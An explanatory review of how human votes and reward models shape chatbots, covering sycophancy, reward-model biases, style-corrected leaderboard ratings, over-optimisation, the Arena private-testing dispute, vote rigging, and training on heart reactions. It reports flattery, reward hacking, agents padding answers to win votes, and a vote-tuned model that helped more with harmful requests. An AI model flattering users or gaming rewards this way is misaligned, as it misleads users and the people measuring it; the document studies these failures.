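In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too much. One common explanation for such behaviour is that people vote for answers that agree with them, and reward models learn to give those answers higher scores.

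Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the first half of this explanation on three datasets. They selected conversations in which the user made a claim and had a language model rate each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. They checked whether the preferred answer was the more agreeable one.

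| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three. When one Arena answer was more agreeable than the other, voters chose it 59% of the time (28.4 out of 48.2), a modest preference. This result is closer to earlier work than the differing conclusions suggest. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found only slightly more flattery and validation in preferred answers in four datasets.

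Agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the preference for agreement is concentrated where agreement is appropriate. Their Arena results don't fit this very well. The gap in favor of agreement was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, but 19.6 for contested moral or interpersonal claims and 23.4 for invalid ones. A user who has treated a friend badly and wants reassurance may well vote for the answer that excuses it. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3, so annotators there slightly preferred to see such users corrected. Some of these groups may be close to the cut-off of 100 comparisons, and at that size chance alone could shift the gap by about 15 points either way.

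People can also prefer upbeat answers without preferring agreement. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators favoured optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 points, but showed almost no preference for agreement. Reddit's voters, by contrast, preferred a critical stance.

### How reward models enlarge a preference

A reward model can turn a slight preference in the votes into a fixed rule. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this preference and nothing else about formatting. It would add ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the score of every formatted answer. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring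 one will then keep the formatted one every time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied reward models by changing one trait of an answer at a time. They had a language model rewrite an ordinary answer with more of one trait: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote that version to remove the trait, so that both versions being compared had been rewritten. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges on 100 pairs per trait, with three people judging each pair.

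On average, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on over 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, so picking answers at random would have matched people better. Jargon had only a small advantage in the training data, where people chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. The models chose the version with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs.

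The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was around half the time. The LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models do less well when the user suggests an answer to a factual question. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models by adding a correct or incorrect suggestion to the user's message. All five favoured the suggestion, although the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest.

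LLM judges also exaggerate people's preferences on ordinary answers. Findeis and colleagues compared several groups of annotators on the same 10,000 pairs. The strength of the preference for wordier answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. For formatting, it was about 0.22 among experts and 0.29 for the judge. They suggest that the judge, and to some extent the non-experts, follow simpler rules than experts do.

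A judge's instructions can also make flattery more likely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for well-meaning values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour flattery. They trained one small chatbot with a judge told to emphasise one of these values, and another with a judge told to play it down. Emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points on average. Values picked at random moved it in either direction, so the danger comes more from particular instructions than from asking a judge to be kind.

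Developers can reduce such biases by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall RewardBench scores did not drop.

### Correcting ratings for style

A leaderboard can estimate how much style contributed to its voters' choices and subtract that effect from the ratings. Arena introduced this adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, explains the method.

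Style control adds a term for each style trait to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four traits are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each z measures how much more of a trait A's answer has in that particular battle, and each γ measures how much the trait is worth in votes. To calculate z, the method starts with

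(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

where f is the amount of the trait in each answer, and then rescales the result so that the four traits are comparable. Dividing by the sum turns a difference in tokens into a relative one. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. If the long rice answer had 240 tokens and the short one 60, the difference would be 180/300, or 0.6.

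The fit estimates the scores and γ together. It can separate a good model from a wordy one because a model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some battles and shorter in others. The leaderboard publishes the scores without the style terms, so the corrected ratings estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length mattered most, with a γ of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length on the rescaled measure multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between two equally good models, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of the time, a lead of about 43 rating points. Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time and its answers are always one unit longer. Its log-odds of winning are 0.405, of which length accounts for 0.249. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54%,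 so correcting for length cuts the model's lead from 70 points to 27.

The correction changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Corrected ratings depend on which traits the operator includes in the fit. Claude 3 Opus rises further when the correction covers only formatting than when it covers both formatting and length. The coefficient for lists (γ) is 0.111 when the fit includes only formatting, but 0.031 when it also includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the fit can attribute the same votes to either trait.

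Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found similar effects among users of its own chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Correcting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Correcting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. The version of o3 that Scale AI used often returned plain text, so its low rank was partly due to how it had been connected to the application.

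AlpacaEval applies the same idea to an LLM judge. Its length-controlled version fits a formula to the judge's verdicts, including a term for the difference in length between the system's answer and the baseline's. It then calculates the win rate that the formula predicts with that difference set to zero. The length term is

tanh((f_A − f_B) / σ),

where σ here is the standard deviation of the length differences and tanh is a function that levels off at 1 and −1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so beyond a certain point extra length has almost no further effect. Unlike Arena's measure, this one depends on the absolute difference. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 counts as almost a tie if typical differences run to hundreds of tokens.

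### Does the correction remove padding or content?

Style control adjusts for length as if it were only a matter of style, but some answers are long because they contain more. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If voters reward the reasoning, the fit may attribute part of that reward to length, and the correction then removes that part from the scores of models that explain their work. In the rice example, most of B's extra tips are sound, so its length is partly useful detail, but it also makes the advice to stir easier to miss.

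Longer answers clearly do better in Arena's votes, and the single-trait tests suggest that real content explains some of this advantage. When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated one of five traits in an answer, such as length, while trying to keep the rest the same, people on average slightly disliked the result (a correlation of −0.12). This is weak evidence, because the average covers all five traits and the judges were not Arena voters. A firmer test would show voters long and short versions of the same answer at random, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run trials of this kind.

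Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and guessed that they associated the wait with deeper thought. It therefore corrected for loading time too, which moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But it also found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on hard prompts. On those prompts, the extra time was at least partly needed to produce a better answer, so the correction may have penalised a real improvement.

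A correction can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for traits that someone has measured. Arena's first correction ignored tone. In 2025, Arena had a language model sort chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and the number of emojis to the correction. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the change, xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking and Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. These results are observational too, so cheerful replies may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

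A single style correction doesn't suit every use. In August 2025 Arena went back to uncorrected ratings for chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Tastes also vary within a dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although annotators overall strongly preferred lists. A single style coefficient γ would describe that minority's preferences badly.

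For someone choosing a chatbot, the uncorrected rating better predicts which answers people will pick, since users get the chatbot's style along with its content. The corrected rating is a better guess at which chatbot has the stronger content, provided the measured style traits don't themselves make answers more useful.

Correcting a reward model carries an extra risk, because training a chatbot on the corrected scores can change its behaviour in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, but it also sounded more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When it was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.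 The researchers conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another trait. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model writes answers that differ from those in the test set, and any new bias appears only in the chatbot's answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out either failure. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select its answers, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the resulting answers.

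## What happens when developers train or select models to win votes?

Developers use votes both to train models and to choose between finished ones. A company might enter ten versions of its next chatbot on Arena under anonymous names and release the one with the highest rating. Even if every vote is honest, that rating will probably be too high, because the top version usually won partly by chance.

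### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose the ten versions are identical copies with a true rating of 1400, and each rating estimated from votes has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The company looks only at the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning copy will seem to have a rating of about 1412, even though it is no better than the other nine. The expected overestimate is 4.5 points with two copies and 18 with fifty.

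Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the versions' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 8 points, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 points, and the best of ten looks 17.4 points better than the average version. On average, half of that lead is real and half is error. Picking the winner still makes sense, because it should be 8.7 points better than a version picked at random, but its measured rating will tend to be too high. A rating based only on votes collected after the choice avoids this bias, because those votes didn't affect which version was chosen.

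The same thing happens when a reward model picks the best of sixteen replies to the rice question. The reply it picks tends to be better than average, but its score also tends to be too high.

### When quality starts to fall

This kind of luck makes an improvement look bigger than it is, but it doesn't make the answers worse. Quality falls when the reward model's errors grow as answers become more unusual. During training, a chatbot can produce replies unlike any in the preference data, and a few of them will score very highly for bad reasons, such as a reply about rice that is nearly all headings and encouragement. Training then makes such replies more common.

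Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of over-optimisation at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on about 100,000 preference pairs labelled by the large one. They then used each small model to select a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot, and scored the results with the large model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then often fell.

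The researchers described the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the ones it gave at the start. For choosing the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With sixteen answers, it is 1.84 and d is 1.35. The gain in the large model's score followed two formulas:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers,

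R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the errors offset that improvement. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2, which a developer reaches by picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 16 gives 90% of the possible gain. Losing the whole gain would require d = 4, or picking from about 24 million answers to each prompt, so a developer who only selects among finished answers is unlikely to lose it all. Reinforcement learning can move a chatbot much further from its starting point.

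Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher peaks. But the large model's labels were perfectly consistent and the small models were trained directly on them, so the curves show only the loss in quality from copying a judge imperfectly. They don't measure any difference between what voters choose and what helps them.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that models trained with DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model, also improve and then get worse, sometimes before finishing the first pass through the data. One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the decline when they chose the best of n answers.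 Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), because reward models that learn from the same data often make the same mistakes, and a chatbot can still exploit those mistakes when more reward models are added.

### The dispute over private testing

In the best-known argument about selecting models by votes, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

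The researchers collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They counted 27 versions from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic groups had none. Developers did not have to release the versions they tested or publish their scores.

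LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that the policy was secret or that it favoured anyone. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The existence of private tests was public, because LMSYS (2024) had announced in March 2024 that it worked with open-source and commercial developers on "preview testing". But LMArena also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing one did not. A policy open to everyone still favours the companies that know about it, and Cohere's researchers say they learned of this one only by asking in November 2024.

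Singh and colleagues estimate a much larger benefit from testing multiple versions than LMArena does. They simulated a developer's versions, with ratings scattered around 1200, and recorded the highest rating. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere in the paper they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

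Both estimates depend mainly on how widely the versions' measured ratings vary. The table gives the expected lead of the best version over the average one for four different values of the ratings' standard deviation.

| Versions tested | SD of 5 points | SD of 8 points | SD of 27 points | SD of 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 42 | 100 |
| 20 | 9 | 15 | 50 | 121 |
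| 27 | 10 | 16 | 54 | 130 |
| 50 | 11 | 18 | 61 | 146 |

LMArena's estimate of 11 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5, which is roughly the error in a rating from 3,000 votes if about a third of them count as half wins. The estimate is therefore consistent with fifty identical copies of a model whose ratings differ only by chance. Singh and colleagues' figure of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65, while their figure of 50 points requires 27, so the two can't come from the same standard deviation. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily and that it had nothing to do with real models on the site.

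The objection is fair, but assuming identical copies is hardly more realistic. A developer near the end of a project usually has several candidates that are good at different things. If their true ratings vary by 27 points, most of the winner's lead is real, and its published rating is about right for that version. The developer also has a real advantage over a competitor that had to guess which of its own candidates voters would like. LMArena addresses how much luck inflates a rating, while Singh and colleagues mostly ask how much a company gains from having more attempts than its rivals. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 versions differed.

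In one of two small tests on Arena, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and they do, widely. The test was meant to show that a developer could publish the higher of two ratings that differ only by chance.

The researchers then entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the reported margins are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably did differ. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that real candidates can vary by much more than 5 points.

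As LMArena said, fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, though perhaps not quickly. If the 3,000 original votes stay in the calculation, an excess of 11 points falls to 6.6 after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1 after 30,000. No user would notice an 11-point lead, but it could decide first place on a close leaderboard. The excess is also largest in the first days after a release, when journalists and customers are looking.

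### Who gets the data?

Private testing also gives a developer data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt visitors send to that model. When Cohere increased its test versions from one to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues say that developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

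How often Arena shows a model also matters. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to be affected. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

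LMArena and the study disagree less about the totals than their exchange suggests. LMArena complained that the study put open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It counts another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a chatbot on three mixtures of examples, containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, while keeping the total amount of training the same. The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The data helped little on other tasks the researchers cared about.

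LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so no person voted on these answers. The experiment does show that Arena data helps a chatbot score higher with that judge on prompts that resemble Arena's. The experiment by Frick and colleagues is a better guide to the effect on human votes. In it, training on mostly Arena prompts with the best reward model raised a chatbot's rating by 38 points.

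### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for the Maverick model, which put the model in second place. But that rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customised for human preference, and that Meta had interpreted the site's policy differently from how Arena intended. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to change its rules and added the downloadable version of the model to the leaderboard, where it first ranked 32nd.

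The experimental version's rating had very little to do with luck, and the model would have kept winning however many more votes Arena collected. The rating misled people because it was for a model they couldn't get. The case also shows how far tuning for votes can move a model up the leaderboard, although the two versions may have differed in more than style.

Arena has never objected in principle to developers trying to win votes. In a 2025 post introducing the company, LMArena said it was positive when testing before release helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". Whether it is positive depends on how well a vote reflects what the voter needs, which Arena's ratings can't show.

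### Votes cast to move a ranking

A developer or a fan could also try to raise a model's rating by voting dishonestly. Battles are anonymous, but chatbots have recognisable habits. Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that an attacker could identify, more than 95% of the time, which model had written an answer. In their simulations, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking noticeably. They worked with Arena's operators on defences, such as better detection of automated voting.

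*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), by Min, Pang and colleagues, used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks on the rankings. A few hundred dishonest votes could move a model up several places, partly because its rating also depends on votes in battles between other models. Careless voting can have similar effects. Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that a model could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were poor quality.

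These studies show that rigging was possible, but not that it was common. They also assumed weaker defences than a site with a commercial reputation to protect probably has now.

### Ten agents learn from votes

*RSI Arena*, an experiment from autumn 2026, followed ten AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as they developed a first model and then a second one trained on votes. Each agent started with the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which could predict text but had not learned to act as an assistant. Each had six days, up to 1,000 hours of GPU time, and up to $300 of credit to pay for running the agent itself. They chose their own data and methods, and their instructions did not mention safety.

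The researchers tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks and in a blind arena. They used NVIDIA's own assistant, trained from the same starting model, as a reference. Visitors clearly preferred longer answers, which won 72% of decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles its own model had played, including both answers and the vote. The agents then had another three days to improve their models, and nobody interpreted the votes for them. A second arena compared the new models with the same NVIDIA reference. The researchers measured each model's progress by the gap between its rating and the reference's, adjusted for length and formatting.

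Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap, and the median improvement over all ten was 28 points. The table below shows four models that changed in quite different ways. Its last column gives the change in benchmark progress, on a scale where the starting model is 0 and NVIDIA's assistant is 100.

| Agent that trained the model | Gap before votes | Gap after votes | Median answer (tokens) | Benchmark change |
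|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −207 | −35 | 61 to 508 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | −160 | −62 | 326 to 322 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −92 | −24 | became longer | −18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1 | +7 | 519 to 305 | +11 |

DeepSeek's agent had the largest gain, and its model's median answer became more than eight times as long. The added length may have made the answers more useful, since the original median of 61 tokens is only two or three sentences, too short for many of the questions people asked. The model still gained 172 points after the adjustment for length. Step's agent gained 98 points with almost no change in length, and Astra's model kept its place with shorter answers.

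The agents' records show that they made useful repairs and also tried to please voters. They noticed incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals in the battles and changed their training to fix them. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and wrote its instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. Another chose its prompts and model versions using a reward model that predicted the votes about as well as answer length alone, by the agent's own measurement. The researchers found no sign that any agent had tried to manipulate the voting itself.

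Across the ten models, changes in rating had a rank correlation of −0.19 with changes on the benchmarks. The model from MiniMax's agent gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 points of benchmark progress. Much of that loss came from formatting. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, up from 80. Its score on an instruction-following test also fell from 25.0 to 16.3, so it did get worse at doing exactly what a prompt asks.

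The same model gave much more help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with such requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes may not have caused this, since three other models gave less help with harmful requests after the second stage, including DeepSeek's, whose score fell from 12.2 to 1.2. The MiniMax model also did better on a test of honesty under pressure. Neither the instructions nor the votes were about safety, so it could improve or worsen without the agents noticing.

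The vote counts are too small for confident claims about most of the models. The ratings used 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second, or about 145 and 200 battles per model on average. By a rough calculation, each rating has a standard error of 20 to 25 points. The change in one model's gap depends on four ratings, so its standard error is about 45 points. DeepSeek's improvement is much larger than that, but the median improvement is not.

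The result of eight out of ten is also weaker than it looks. Ten fair coins give eight or more heads about 5% of the time, and these ten results are not independent because they all use the same two ratings for NVIDIA's assistant. If chance made the assistant look a little too good in the first arena, every agent would seem to have improved in the second. With only ten models, the measured correlation of −0.19 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relation to a moderate positive one, so the study found no link between the two kinds of progress but can't rule one out.

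There was also no comparison group of agents that got three more days without the votes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that each agent ran only once.

Astra's model and NVIDIA's assistant were tied in both stages after the adjustment for style. When the researchers paired them directly in a short extra round, voters picked NVIDIA's assistant 39 times, Astra's model 18 times, and neither eight times. Some of these battles allowed web search, which the main ratings exclude. Even so, a developer who read only the adjusted ratings would have misjudged which assistant visitors preferred.

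### Arena's customers and rules

Arena, which began as a student project at Berkeley in 2023, now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It sells AI developers and other businesses an evaluation service with detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay according to how much they use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, announced in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026 that revenue was running at more than $100 million a year. He also reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors.

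Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and at $3.1 billion by October (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

This is an obvious conflict of interest, though not proof of bias. The companies with the most to gain from a high rank are also likely customers for private evaluations. But a leaderboard that people stopped trusting would soon be worth little to those customers. In 2025 LMArena promised never to sacrifice community trust or good science for commercial success. Outsiders can check part of this because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, but they can't check ratings against the unpublished votes.

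Arena has tightened its rules since the disputes of 2025. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of any model its developer tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025 Arena had planned this label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. The newer rule applies to all developers, but Arena no longer specifies how many fresh votes are enough.

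Another rule covers cases like Maverick. A developer that wants an early Arena score for a model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights battles so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings.

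Arena's rules still allow much of what Singh and colleagues objected to. They asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer can test privately at a time, for example to three. Arena lets developers test several versions, limited only by its capacity, and withdraw an unreleased one before its rating has settled. It also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. At least a fifth of battles must be between public models, so up to four fifths can include unreleased ones. Visitors who vote in those battles may never find out what happened to the models they chose.

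## Do reward models trained on live reactions predict what users do?

Companies with their own chat products can collect reactions from their own users instead of relying on Arena's visitors. They can record hearts and thumbs, as well as whether users ask for another answer or come back the next day. These live reactions are cheap to collect and come from the people the companies want to serve. But people react for many reasons, so training a chatbot on reactions may produce more of them without improving the chatbot.

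### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's reward model for hearts, called P[Love], to estimate the probability that a message will receive one. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and used a million messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of its conversation. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they raised the share of such messages to 10% in the training data. The scores are therefore far higher than the real probabilities and are useful only for comparisons.

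Hearts don't form preference pairs, because each one belongs to a single answer in its own conversation. Instead of the Bradley–Terry loss, Han and colleagues used a loss for yes-or-no labels:

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

where s is 1 if the message got a heart and 0 if it didn't, and p is the predicted probability. To check that such labels can teach a model to choose between answers, they took Anthropic's preference pairs, kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had rejected it. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on complete pairs. That is encouraging, but a 0 in this test meant that someone had rejected the answer. With hearts, a 0 usually means that nobody reacted.

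On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it scores a random message with a heart higher than a random message without one. Hearts are so rare that it still can't predict individual ones. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, only about 2% of the top-scoring 1% of messages would get a heart. The messages compared in the AUROC also come from different conversations, so P[Love] can get a high AUROC just by recognising the kinds of chat in which people leave hearts, whatever the chatbot writes.

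Averages are much easier to predict. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the mean P[Love] scores of ten past versions of the chatbot and the change in the rate of heart reactions in each version's A/B test. An A/B test randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares what they do.

With only ten points, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the link is real but may be much weaker than it looks. The correlation doesn't show how well P[Love] would judge a version trained on P[Love] scores, because none of the ten versions was trained to collect hearts. It is also a correlation with hearts rather than satisfaction. Han and colleagues say the score mainly captures a positive tone, and they recommend using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

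The researchers chose hearts partly because users who leave them are more likely to come back. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. Users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds raises that to 31.6%. This is a small increase for a very large difference in hearts, and the hearts may not cause it, since people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and return more often.

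### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward model weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward model weighted at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. In training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran an A/B test in which each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

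| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users leave only about 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The moderate version's gain is 9.7% (95% interval 0.7% to 18.7%), and the aggressive version's is 28% (18.7% to 37.4%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is greater. The aggressive version's gain is still safely above zero, but the moderate version's may not be. P[Love]'s mean score had risen by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, so it predicted the direction correctly but somewhat overestimated the size of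 the gains.

The gain is also tiny in absolute terms, since the aggressive version raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to only 0.128%. If the heart ratio in the retention analysis is also a share of messages, an increase of that size would be associated with only about 0.02% higher odds of a user returning.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in reward scores aren't meaningful; only differences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the moderate version's gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means they would prefer it about 56% of the time. The rate of unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them also rose, from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both new versions.

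The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its messages changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may well be what people want. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

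In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users may give a heart at the end of a chat for the whole conversation, but P[Love] learns to attribute the heart to the goodbye. It can't learn from this data that the same goodbye would be unwelcome three messages earlier.

Training then made goodbyes more common. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because a question keeps the conversation open.

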